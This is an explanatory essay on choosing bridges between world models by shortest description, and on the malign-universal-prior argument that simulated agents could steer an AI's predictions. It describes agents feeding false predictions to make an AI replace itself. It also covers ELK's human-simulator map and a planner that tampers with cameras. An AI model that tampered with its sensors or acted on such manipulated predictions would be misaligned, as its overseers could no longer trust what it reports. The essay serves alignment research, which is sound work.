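# Can simulated agents steer the choice of a shortest bridge between world models?

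## What is a bridge between world models, and how is one chosen by shortest description?

A world model is a formal description of how the world works, with its own list of basic things and states. An agent, human or artificial, that replaces one world model with another needs to know what the old terms correspond to in the new one. A bridge is a map between the states or quantities of one model and those of the other. In a well-known example from physics, the temperature of a gas in a model that contains only pressure, volume and heat corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a model made of particles.

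Many bridges will usually fit the same evidence, so the agent or its designers need a rule for choosing among them. One proposal is to take the one with the shortest description. This has the appeal of Occam's razor, but it may also have an unusual weakness. According to an argument about a related method of prediction, some short programs fit data well because they simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants work out what someone will use the program for and shape its output to suit themselves. Whether something similar could happen to a bridge depends on exactly what the rule selects and from what evidence.

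### Goals that lose their meaning

A designer who writes a goal by hand writes it in terms of a world model she understands. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal treatment of what can go wrong when the agent later changes models. De Blanc calls a world model an "ontology", and an ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a better model in which its goal no longer has a definite meaning. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It now predicts the world better but has no way to tell which states of the world it should prefer.

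One way around the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward signal that arrives on an input channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. In the standard example, given by Soares in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), an agent of this kind is rewarded for smiling faces on its video feed. If it is capable enough, it will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera.

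So the goal has to refer to the world, and then someone has to find its terms inside the model. Soares calls this ontology identification and illustrates it with a deliberately simple goal, making diamond, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Even this is hard to locate in an arbitrary program that predicts the agent's observations well. Fixing the terms in advance does not help much. The LessWrong page *ontology identification* describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that its designers know where to look for carbon. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available hypothesis is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe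 around that computer.

De Blanc's remedy is a bridge, a map φ from the states of the agent's new model, O₁, to the states of its old model, O₀. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀, so the agent can value a state of O₁ by translating it back with φ and applying U to the result. The new utility function is therefore U∘φ. The map may be probabilistic, sending one new state to a probability distribution over old ones.

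To find φ, de Blanc considers only models with finitely many hidden states, in which each action moves the agent between states with certain probabilities and each state produces certain sensor readings. He wants a map that depends only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled, and that comes as close as possible to an isomorphism, a perfect one-to-one match of structure. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, going the other way (it need not be a true inverse). With a good pair of maps, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should agree as well. He measures each discrepancy by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly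 one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair with the smallest total.

De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points and reported the best result. Both ends of the new corridor map to the corresponding ends of the old one, and the new center square splits almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old middle squares. Composing this map with the old utility function gives the right-hand square a value of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope.

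This is an easy test, since the agent can see the right end in both models and the sensor readings alone nearly determine the bridge. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is intractable for large models. His search also kept stopping at different local optima. Four years later, Soares described the paper as a preliminary examination of a problem that remained open.

De Blanc's score does not penalize complicated maps. Neither does a more recent definition in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), where a linear ontology translation is a linear map that turns one ontology's description of every item into exactly the other's. This definition specifies what a correct translation would be, but it gives a designer no way to choose among the many maps that may pass when she can check only some of the items.

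### Measuring the length of a description

Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write it as

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

where p ranges over programs and U is the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. In effect U is a choice of programming language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line loop prints it. The other comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly the shortest program for it does little more than quote the string in full.

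Bridges call for a conditional version, which measures how much it takes to describe x for someone who already has y:

K(x | y) = min { length(p) : U(y, p) = x }

If y contains most of the complexity of x, this number is small even when K(x) is large. A map between two models can therefore have a short description even when both models are huge, because its program can use anything in them without describing it again. The program must still specify which part to use, which adds to its length.

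The obvious complaint is that lengths depend on the language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two reference machines A and B, and write, once, an interpreter that lets B run programs made for A. Any program for A, with this interpreter in front of it, is now a program for B, so B's shortest description of x can exceed A's by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. Hence, for some constant c and every x,

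|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant depends on the two machines and not on x. It hardly matters for an object millions of bits long, but for a bridge of a hundred bits it can be larger than the difference in length between two candidates. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference between its description lengths on the two machines arbitrarily large. The measure also serves only as an ideal, because no program can find the shortest program for every input. Statisticians who use the idea therefore work with restricted languages in which they can compute the lengths.

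Ray Solomonoff turned description lengths into probabilities in 1964. His universal prior gives each program of length L the weight 2^(−L), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. One extra bit halves the weight. The probability of seeing data that begin with x is then the sum

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

over the programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out programs that merely pad a shorter one with idle bits). To predict, one discards every program that has already contradicted the data and lets the rest vote by weight. If some computable process generates the data, these predictions converge on the true probabilities.

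That theorem is the main support for the whole approach, but it is easy to read too much into it. Sterkenburg argues that the convergence occurs because the mixture dominates every computable hypothesis, meaning it gives each one some weight, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. In any case, the theorem concerns the prediction of further data from the same source. It does not guarantee that the shortest map between two models is the intended bridge, the one the designers would endorse if they fully understood it.

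The last piece of equipment is the two-part code, which allows a hypothesis to be slightly wrong. Grünwald gives the score for a hypothesis H and data D as

L(H) + L(D | H)

that is, the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data once one has the hypothesis. The lowest total wins. Consider a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can write out every time in full, or one can state Newton's law, list the heights, and add the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. With enough rows the second way is much shorter. A hypothesis with a very loose fit is cheap to state and expensive to correct, and one that follows every wobble in the measurements has the opposite fault.

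*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as a message between two people, a setup that suits bridges well. Alice and Bob have the same inputs, and Alice also has the right answer for each one. She wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible, so she sends a rule, then whatever he needs to correct the rule's mistakes.

### Scoring a bridge

Let the inputs be states of the new model, the answers be terms of the old one, and the rule be a map f. The checked cases are the situations in which someone can compare f with an answer they take to be correct. Putting f in the place of Grünwald's hypothesis gives the selection rule: choose the f that minimises

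K(f | old model, new model) + bits needed to correct f on the checked cases

For yes-or-no answers, if f is wrong on k of n checked cases, the correction term consists of about log₂(n + 1) bits to give the number of mistakes and log₂ C(n, k) bits to identify them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same binomial term for the number of bits needed to single out data within a larger set.

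Suppose a thermostat's world model has two states, "warm room" and "cold room", and its goal is the warm one. Its makers replace this model with one that tracks the position and velocity of every molecule in the house. They have a log of 1,000 past moments, each with the state of the molecules and the old thermostat's label, warm or cold. At ten of those moments, the sun was shining on the sensor and the thermostat recorded "warm" although the room was cold.

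One candidate, the room map, outputs "warm" when the average kinetic energy of all the air in the room is above a threshold. The other, the sensor map, applies the same test to the air within a centimetre of the sensor. It needs a longer program because it must also specify where the sensor is. As an invented example, suppose the room map's program takes 90 bits and the sensor map's takes 130.

| Cost in bits | Room map | Sensor map |
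|---|---|---|
| The map itself, given both models | 90 | 130 |
| Stating the number of mismatches | 10 | 10 |
| Stating which moments they are | 78 | 0 |
| Total | 178 | 140 |

The sensor map gives a description 38 bits shorter, so the universal prior favours it by more than two hundred billion to one. It is still the wrong map, because a heating system that used it could satisfy its goal by warming one cubic centimetre of air. For comparison, a map that answers "cold" no matter what the particles do takes very few bits to state, but if the log records "warm" 400 times, it needs about 976 bits of corrections. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the limiting case, a hypothesis with no content, which leaves all the data to be written out literally.

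The result depends on a few sunny occasions in the log. With four, the room map would have won by about 5 bits; with five, it loses by about 3. If the makers had checked the log against a second thermometer and corrected the ten false entries, the room map would have won with a total of 100 bits, against 218 for the sensor map. In each case the rule picks the map that gives the shortest account of the logged answers, and the answers in the uncorrected log were about the sensor.

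*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) notes that a hypothesis permitting only the observed data can always reach the lowest total, so the aim has to be a total close to the minimum with a simple first part. In the thermostat's case, one could build the ten exceptions into the room map itself. The program would grow to roughly 178 bits, the corrections would vanish, and the total would barely change. This is harmless because the two versions of the room map agree at every moment outside the log. The sensor map appears when the exceptions have a common cause and naming that cause takes fewer bits than listing them. Here, 40 bits to locate the sensor replace a 78-bit list. Because the cause also operates outside the log, the sensor map's errors continue there too.

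This failure did not require scheming agents in a simulated world, and work on machine learning describes a similar one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty of its first technical report as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An intended map, which ARC calls the direct translator, reads the answer to a question off the AI's internal state. An unintended one, the human simulator, works out what a person looking at the available evidence would believe. ARC's *ELK prize results* covers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. These cases are worse than the thermostat example, where the sensor map was the longer program and was chosen only because of errors in the log, so cleaning the log was enough to rule it out. When the unintended map is also the shorter one, it is chosen even with a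 flawless log, unless the log includes enough cases in which the person would have been fooled.

### Three selection problems

"Choose the bridge with the shortest description" can mean at least three things. They differ in what the chooser already has.

(a) *Choosing a world model and a bridge rule together from sensor data.* A bridge rule is the special case of a bridge that links physical events in a world model to the agent's own observations. Here the agent starts with nothing except its stream of inputs and looks for the lowest total of

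K(world model) + K(bridge rule | world model) + bits needed to correct the predicted inputs

so that a simpler world can pay for a longer bridge rule, and the reverse. A thermostat in this position would have only its sensor record, from which it would have to arrive at particle physics and at its own place on the wall. Solomonoff's method is the idealised solution, although it does not keep the parts separate: a single program produces the input stream, and any computable process whatever may be inside it. The method also treats the agent as standing outside the world it predicts. What should replace it for an agent that is itself a piece of that world is the problem that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list as naturalized induction.

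(b) *Choosing a map between two fixed models.* Both models are given, so their descriptions don't count toward the length, and the search is only over f. De Blanc's corridor and the thermostat with its log are problems of this type. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) opens with another. It describes a system trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions with good-looking results. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor's internal state may well register the tampering even though the footage does not, and people need a map from that state into terms they understand. The right map can still be long even though the predictor is given. In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant observes that a strong demand for simplicity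 could rule out the direct translator, since it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

(c) *Choosing a program that picks out a person's values or judgement.* Suppose the thermostat's makers want to know whether the room's occupant would, on reflection, call it comfortable, rather than whether it is warm. The checked cases are now her past answers, and the program must reproduce her judgement in situations she has never judged, which are most of them. A map of type (b) raises such questions in edge cases. The page *ontology identification* gives the example of a diamond-making agent that discovers neutrons and must decide whether carbon-14, a heavier isotope, still counts as carbon. Its old model contained no answer because it did not distinguish between isotopes. The page compares this with people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees once they think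 of a person as a collection of mental capacities, some of which chimpanzees have. When the target is someone's values, nearly every case is of this kind, and one obvious way for a program to get the answers right is to run a model of that person's thinking.

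## Why might the shortest program that fits the data contain agents with aims of their own?

A program that reproduces a person's judgement by running a model of her thinking contains, in some sense, a thinker. In his 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that thinkers can also appear in programs nobody intended to contain them, as inhabitants of simulated worlds. Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to a premise and a conclusion in 2018, and Mark Xu added examples and rough estimates in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists both follow-ups and later variations.

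These writers call the inhabitants consequentialists, meaning only that they are agents with preferences. A prior is malign if such simulated agents can steer its predictions towards their own ends. All three posts are about someone using the universal prior to predict observations, so they are most relevant to choosing a world model and a bridge rule together. They do not discuss maps between two models that are already fixed.

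### Short programs that take a detour

Xu begins with an invented programming language, python^10. Before a python^10 program runs, the computer deletes every letter and digit that does not appear ten times in a row, replaces each run of ten with a single copy, and passes the result to ordinary Python. Text inside quotation marks is exempt. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, because each of the five letters in the command "print" must be typed ten times. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. Spelling out exec takes 40 characters, and the rest can then go inside quotation marks in ordinary Python, for a total of 66. This saves only one character, but with a thousand letters of commands the saving would be almost nine thousand.

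So for nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program is a Python program run through exec. Even without exec, once programs are long enough, the shortest one would first define an interpreter for some other language and then continue in that language. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would lack it too, because they run through exec. Checking only straightforward python^10 programs would therefore give a false idea of what a search for the shortest program finds.

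Xu then applies this to predicting what a particular person will type next. One program simulates the person and her immediate surroundings. Others simulate the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and look up what she types. The universal prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time, and the larger simulation may well be the shorter program. A room is full of arbitrary detail that a program would have to describe, whereas a universe may need only a few laws and a simple starting state. But a program that simulates the universe must also pick out one keyboard in all of space and time, and the instructions for doing so are likely to be very complicated.

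A program could also run a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read the typing from their simulation. If their universe has simpler laws than ours, this may take fewer bits than describing our universe directly. This would be a detour like exec, except that the other universe's inhabitants could interfere.

### How agents get into a prediction

In Christiano's example, someone builds a camera in 2020, records a sequence of bits from it, conditions the universal prior on that sequence, and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. The sequence is not natural from the standpoint of fundamental physics, so a program that produces it needs to specify how the camera works and where it is, down to the planet and the device. Christiano thought this description was long enough that some quite different program might be shorter.

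The argument starts from the observation that simple laws can produce life. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off, each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, yet the patterns can become very rich. Christiano expected that Turing machines (simple idealised computers) with as few as two to four internal states could run universes hospitable to life. Xu adds that evolution is a fairly simple regularity and so probably appears in many of these universes. If a hospitable universe runs for long enough, the descendants of its first living things may control most of it. The program that runs this universe contains only some laws, a starting state and a rule for reading out bits, with no description of those descendants.

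Over a long history, these descendants could work out the laws of their world. If the laws are simple, they will know that a short program runs their world, and that anyone who uses the universal prior, in any universe, therefore gives that program some weight. They can influence such a user's predictions without physical contact, because the prior covers all programs, including theirs. Their actions affect those predictions to the extent that they change the program's output.

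To use this, they need an output channel, a place from which the program reads its bits. Xu illustrates the idea with our own universe. Some program simulates it and, from the year 2100 on, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control that program's output by moving iron. It would be a poor use of effort, though, because the reading rule is long and the program has little weight. Agents in the Game of Life would do better with cells that were on at the start, which take few bits to pick out. Since weight falls so fast with length, a handful of simple channels may carry most of the influence available, and the agents may need to give up only small regions of their world to use them. (Whether they could tell which channels matter is in dispute.)

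Agents may be unable to influence the simplest channels, because a program that reads a cell from the first moment will have produced a long output before any life exists. Xu repeats Christiano's answer that the competing program, which simulates our universe and reads the camera, must also begin at a particular late moment, and the bits that specify this moment count against it. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions. For example, 10^100 takes fewer symbols to write than a typical thirteen-digit number.

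The agents' output must next match the data, or their program is no longer a candidate. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano, who calls this stage "getting our foot in the door". The agents search other universes for places where someone bases important decisions on a version of the universal prior that gives the agents' own world a lot of weight. They choose among these places at random, in proportion to how much each place matters to them and how much weight the prior used there gives their world and channel. Then they work out what the sensor at the chosen place will record, probably by simulation, and send that sequence through their channel.

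As long as the agents do this, their world predicts very well, but they can send something else when a decision they care about comes up. In Xu's deliberately contrived example, a user asks the prior which program she should write and run next. If she acts on a false prediction, she may run a program with the agents' values. The next observation may expose the error and rule out the program that contains the agents, so a false prediction makes sense only if influencing that one decision is worth the loss. Christiano suspected that some agents would always predict accurately.

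How far the agents can move a prediction depends on their share of the remaining weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that the next bit is b after data x:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

where xb means x followed by b. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, and the one with the agents is two bits shorter. It then has four times the weight of the honest one. If the honest program continues with 0 and the agents send 1, the user assigns 1 a probability of 80 per cent. With a ten-bit lead the figure would be 99.9 per cent, and if the agents' program were ten bits longer, about 0.1 per cent.

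The idea of manipulating a reasoner by simulating it does not depend on the universal prior. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a superintelligence that runs so many copies of an AI that the AI's likeliest explanation of its inputs is that it is one of the copies. The article credits Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version, in which a friendly AI might use simulations against an unfriendly one, and Christiano comments there that the issue was clear to many people before he wrote about it. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the conclusion depends little on Solomonoff induction. But a rule that chooses the bridge with the shortest description scores length, so the version with programs and bits is the relevant one here.

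### Which of two programs is shorter?

Mikulik restates the argument with the claim about length as its premise. He assumes that, for some strings, it is easier to specify a machine that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string than to specify the string's intended generator. For the camera, the intended generator is a simulation of our universe together with directions to the camera. He concludes that the machine containing the reasoner will dominate the prior probability of those strings. This follows almost directly from the premise because the prior gives more weight to shorter programs, so the dispute is about the premise.

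In terms of bits, the premise requires that

agents' world + rule for reading the output + cost of their choosing this string

be smaller than

our universe + directions to the camera.

The last item on the agents' side is needed because they could send many other strings. If they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending this one, the item adds about 10 bits.

Mikulik claims this only for some strings, and he doubts that most are affected. Xu likewise describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all simple worlds. One suitable world would be enough, even if most simple worlds were lifeless or full of beings with no interest in us. That world would only have to be at least as simple as any honest program that predicts equally well.

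This makes the argument hard to refute, but it does not identify a suitable world. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) lists what such a world would need. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve under them rather than be written into the program, because a program that already contained a description of intelligence could use it to find the predictor in our universe directly. Life should also arise fairly soon, because specifying a very late time may take a long description. The inhabitants must care very much about influencing universes they will never visit, and have plenty of computing power for simulations. Wyeth had previously rejected the argument and now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

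### How small could such a world be?

Xu tries to quantify the agents' side. He uses the Game of Life as a lower bound because people who compete to write the shortest code have already worked on it. Their programs take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the smallest figure because he reasons that the agents can concentrate on users whose reference machine happens to let the agents' world be described briefly. The other two entries are his guesses.

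| Part of the program | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 | 48 |
| Starting pattern, in an 8-by-8 block of cells | 8 | 64 |
| Rule for reading one cell at long intervals | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 16 | 128 |

The starting pattern is the most doubtful entry. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Both are far from intelligent life, and he offers no evidence that any pattern in an 8-by-8 block leads to it. He allows for this by giving a wide range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits).

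He compares this with the information in the user's data. By the time she uses the universal prior to make an important decision, her observations will imply that her universe contains observers, that they have invented the prior, that she is using it with a particular reference machine, and that this decision matters. Xu guesses that this information amounts to at least a megabyte, about eight million bits. Every program that still fits would then be at least a megabyte long. Specifying a world with agents in it would take up little of that length, leaving almost the whole megabyte for details that make the agents likely to care about this decision.

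The conclusion does not follow from the figures. A megabyte of observations can have a much shorter description, and a simulation of our universe with directions to the camera might provide one. Spare room is also no advantage in itself, because every bit used to make the agents' world more suitable makes the program longer. The argument depends on the difference between the agents' total and the honest program's total, and Xu does not estimate the latter. His guesses do support the more modest point that a program containing agents may be short enough to compete, since even 8,000 bits is only a thousandth of a megabyte.

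### The anthropic update

The agents could gain an advantage from knowing how their predictions will be used. The universal prior gives weight to every stream that a program could produce, including the readings of an imaginary sensor inside a star. Simulated agents have no reason to predict such a stream, because nobody will act on it. They can limit themselves to streams that someone feeds to a universal prior to make an important decision. Christiano called this the anthropic update. Jessica Taylor writes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that agents can take into account that a string is going into a Solomonoff inductor with a specific prior, while Solomonoff induction cannot do this on its own.

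The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to at most 1, so a predictor can give some sequences more probability only by giving others less. Agents who want influence are willing to predict badly wherever nothing is at stake for them, which leaves more probability for the sequences they care about.

Xu roughly estimates the size of this effect. The agents' world has a short description on some reference machines and a long one on others, and the agents need to consider only users whose machine makes it short. He is not sure what fraction of universes this leaves, but thinks between one in a million and one in a billion is reasonable. By ignoring the rest, the agents can give each remaining universe a million to a billion times as much of their predictive weight. Since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 and log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30, this is equivalent to making their program 20 to 30 bits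 shorter. Xu also guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them, which would be equivalent to saving another 10 bits.

That would bring the total to 30 to 40 bits. The sensor map in the thermostat example won by 38 bits, so an advantage of this size can settle the choice between two descriptions of similar length. It would not be enough for a program that was otherwise 200 bits too long. And if the agents still have to use bits to make their world one whose inhabitants would care about this decision, they may lose part of the advantage.

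Perhaps an honest program could use the same trick. It would contain a direct instruction to predict the kinds of data that people feed to this universal prior when they make important decisions. It would have no agents inside, so it would never deviate. Christiano replied that the instruction would be long, because it has to define the universal prior within the prior's own programming language. He thinks that even a simple interpreter for a language, written in that language, is much longer than the simplest universes one can write in it. A universe's inhabitants can discover the definition over billions of years, so the program need not contain it. If someone found a compact way to write the instruction, the honest program could be the shorter one. Nobody has written either program, so judgements about which is shorter rest on intuition.

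Intended programs may also use bits to locate the camera. The agents could avoid using those bits, which would separately shorten their bridge rule.

### Must a program that turns malign be longer?

Xu considers a natural objection. If a program predicts the first N bits correctly and then turns against the user, deleting the part that makes it turn should leave a shorter program that predicts those bits equally well, so honest programs would always outweigh malign ones.

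The objection holds for a program with a betrayal written into it. Suppose a programmer adds the instruction "after bit N, output the opposite" to a program. The longer version must contain this instruction and the value of N, and a typical number around a million takes about 20 bits to state. The two versions make the same predictions up to bit N, so the data up to that point cannot favour the longer version, and its weight is less than a millionth of the original's.

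The program that simulates the agents contains laws, a starting state and a reading rule, so it has no such instruction to delete. The agents themselves form the plan to predict well and then deviate, much as a weather simulation produces a particular storm that no line of its code describes. Preventing the deviation would require changing the laws or adding a rule that keeps the agents from influencing the output, which might make the program longer.

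So the plan adds nothing to the program's length, although the agents may not adopt it. Christiano measured this uncertainty in bits too. If a civilisation has a one in a thousand chance of following such a strategy, then picking out the cases where it does takes about 10 bits, which he considered significant but not a huge deal. Civilisations that deviate also compete with civilisations that keep predicting honestly, whose worlds may be just as simple. Even if nine in ten stayed honest, the remaining tenth would hold about a tenth of the combined weight, which is a hundred thousand times the share of a program that uses twenty extra bits to specify a betrayal.

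## Do simulated agents gain because they need a shorter bridge rule?

An agent that has only its sensor data may have to choose a world model and a bridge rule together. The bridge rule links events in the world model to the agent's own observations, so it includes the bits that tell a program where to find the camera. An ordinary hypothesis may need many of these bits. If a hypothesis containing simulated agents needs far fewer, the agents' advantage could come from its shorter bridge rule.

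### What a bridge rule does

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Rob Bensinger, 2013) explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, whose only input is a string of colours that begins cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the centre tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are each black, white or grey, and that the colours show its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours in turn. To predict the next colour, Cai needs laws that describe how the tiles change and a bridge rule that specifies which colour each tile produces.

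Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all the colours Cai has seen so far. The first has a uniform bridge rule, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and gray tiles magenta, but its laws are messy. For example, a white tile between a white tile and a gray one turns black. The second has a single law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge rule contains an exception in which a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The two hypotheses predict different colours for what Cai will see next.

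So complexity can move between the physics and the bridge rule, and Bensinger warns about both extremes. If bridge rules can be arbitrarily complex, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If they must be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the physical world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

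Dropping bridge rules does not seem to work. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger argues that Cai would then collect visual data and discard it, because nothing would connect the colours to its beliefs about tiles. Designers also can't simply fix the rule in advance, because they are not certain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, and the AI's hardware may change.

Bensinger also worries that an agent might penalise complexity too heavily in bridge rules relative to laws of nature, or the reverse. Solomonoff's method has no separate penalties, so a bit saved on the bridge rule counts exactly as much as a bit saved on the laws of nature.

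### Kosoy's argument

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that simulated agents could exploit this. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, she points out that physicists can state their theories briefly because the theories are not about anyone's observations. Quantum field theory describes fields, and using it to predict what someone will see when she turns her head two degrees to the right requires an extremely complex translation from fields to eyes or cameras. A hypothesis that predicts an agent's inputs has to include this translation, so it is long even if the laws are short.

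This matters for a Cartesian agent, one whose hypotheses are about its own stream of inputs and outputs. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020) gives Solomonoff induction as the standard example. Kosoy uses an example to show how oddly such an agent measures simplicity. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI could now consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds except when all the pixels are black, when a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, since the laws would have to mention one camera and one towel. But in the AI's terms the hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all my inputs are zero" is a very short condition.

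AIXI has the same outlook because it uses Solomonoff's method to predict. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely the failures that critics attribute to AIXI when it is part of the world it reasons about, and to prove that they occur.

The agents in Christiano's argument can avoid the long translation. They simulate what the AI sees and write the result into the simplest physical quantities they can control, such as their equivalent of electron spins. A program that runs their universe can then read the result with a short rule.

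The AI then has two explanations for its camera feed. Perhaps it is in the ordinary universe, and a long, arbitrary-looking bridge rule picks out the pixels of one particular camera. Or perhaps it is in the agents' simulation, and the bridge rule is short. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, the universal prior favours it by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion. The AI would be practically certain that it was in a simulation. (Kosoy offers the 100 bits as an illustration and does not derive them.)

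She also puts the argument in terms of explanation. On the ordinary hypothesis, it is an accident that the AI is this agent and not another one, or a clump of dust in outer space, so the program needs extra bits to specify which it is. On the simulation hypothesis, the AI receives these inputs because the agents want to attack this AI.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why they count as attackers if they only simulate what the AI would have seen anyway. Kosoy answered that they can make false predictions when it matters most, for example by making the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different AI. Filan mentioned a variant in which the AI expects a catastrophe if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never does and never finds out that the expectation was false.

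Kosoy thinks the attack could work without the universal prior. In her view, it requires a bias towards simple explanations, a Cartesian agent, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of agents simple universes produce and what those agents would want to simulate. She thinks any powerful agent needs the bias. Relying on weak reasoning is dangerous because the protection disappears as the AI improves. She therefore proposes removing the Cartesian assumption by having the agent consider descriptions of the whole world and search them for places where its own source code is running.

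### Counting all the bits

A shorter bridge rule does not by itself make the whole program shorter. The agents' electron spins could hold a copy of any camera feed from any universe, and the program's total length must account for their holding this one. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, in which Cole Wyeth partly retracts an earlier rebuttal, works through how the lengths add up.

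He starts from a reply to that rebuttal by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory. Wei Dai assumes for simplicity that the user's universe and the agents' universe are deterministic and have the same laws, with possibly different starting conditions. The agents have colonised their universe and can run a trillion simulations of the user's planet in parallel. Each simulation is something like a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. The shortest program for observations made on the real planet then has a length of about

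K(physics) + K(starting conditions of the user's universe | physics) + K(pointer to the planet)

and the shortest program for observations made on one of the copies has a length of about

K(physics) + K(starting conditions of the agents' universe | physics) + K(pointer to the copy)

The pointer is the part of the bridge rule that specifies where to look. As before, the agents and their nanobots need no term of their own. If the two sets of starting conditions are about equally complex, and the two pointers are too, each copy has roughly the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion copies would easily outweigh it. Wei Dai notes that the argument also requires that civilisations like the user's are fairly likely to go on to run such simulations, although he thinks the number of copies would more than compensate for the civilisations that don't.

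Whether the copies add up in this way depends on how a program points to them. If every pointer is a set of coordinates, equally long for a copy and for the original, a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight, which is equivalent to shortening the pointer by 40 bits. But the shortest pointer might instead describe what the copies have in common and then give a number from one to a trillion. The number takes 40 bits, which cancels the gain. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one participant likewise denies that a civilisation gains a factor of a trillion by running a trillion simulations instead of one.

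The pointer was also why Wyeth first rejected the argument. The agents have to specify the user's planet to simulate it, so he thought that their side had to include the same bits as the honest side. He now thinks they have an advantage, which resembles the anthropic update. They care only about decision-makers, so they get most of the pointer without extra bits, whereas an ordinary program needs bits to specify that its observations come from sensors attached to a robot or a brain. But the agents' program also has to describe their own universe. Wyeth concludes that the dispute more or less reduces to whether the laws of that universe are more complicated than a pointer to the user's planet.

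Let L be the number of bits needed to describe our universe. The agents must also single out our universe before they can simulate it.

| Cost in bits | Ordinary program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | L | L |
| The agents' universe | 0 | 60 |
| Rule for reading the output | 150 | 10 |
| Choosing this machine among those that make important decisions | 0 | 50 |
| Total | L + 150 | L + 120 |

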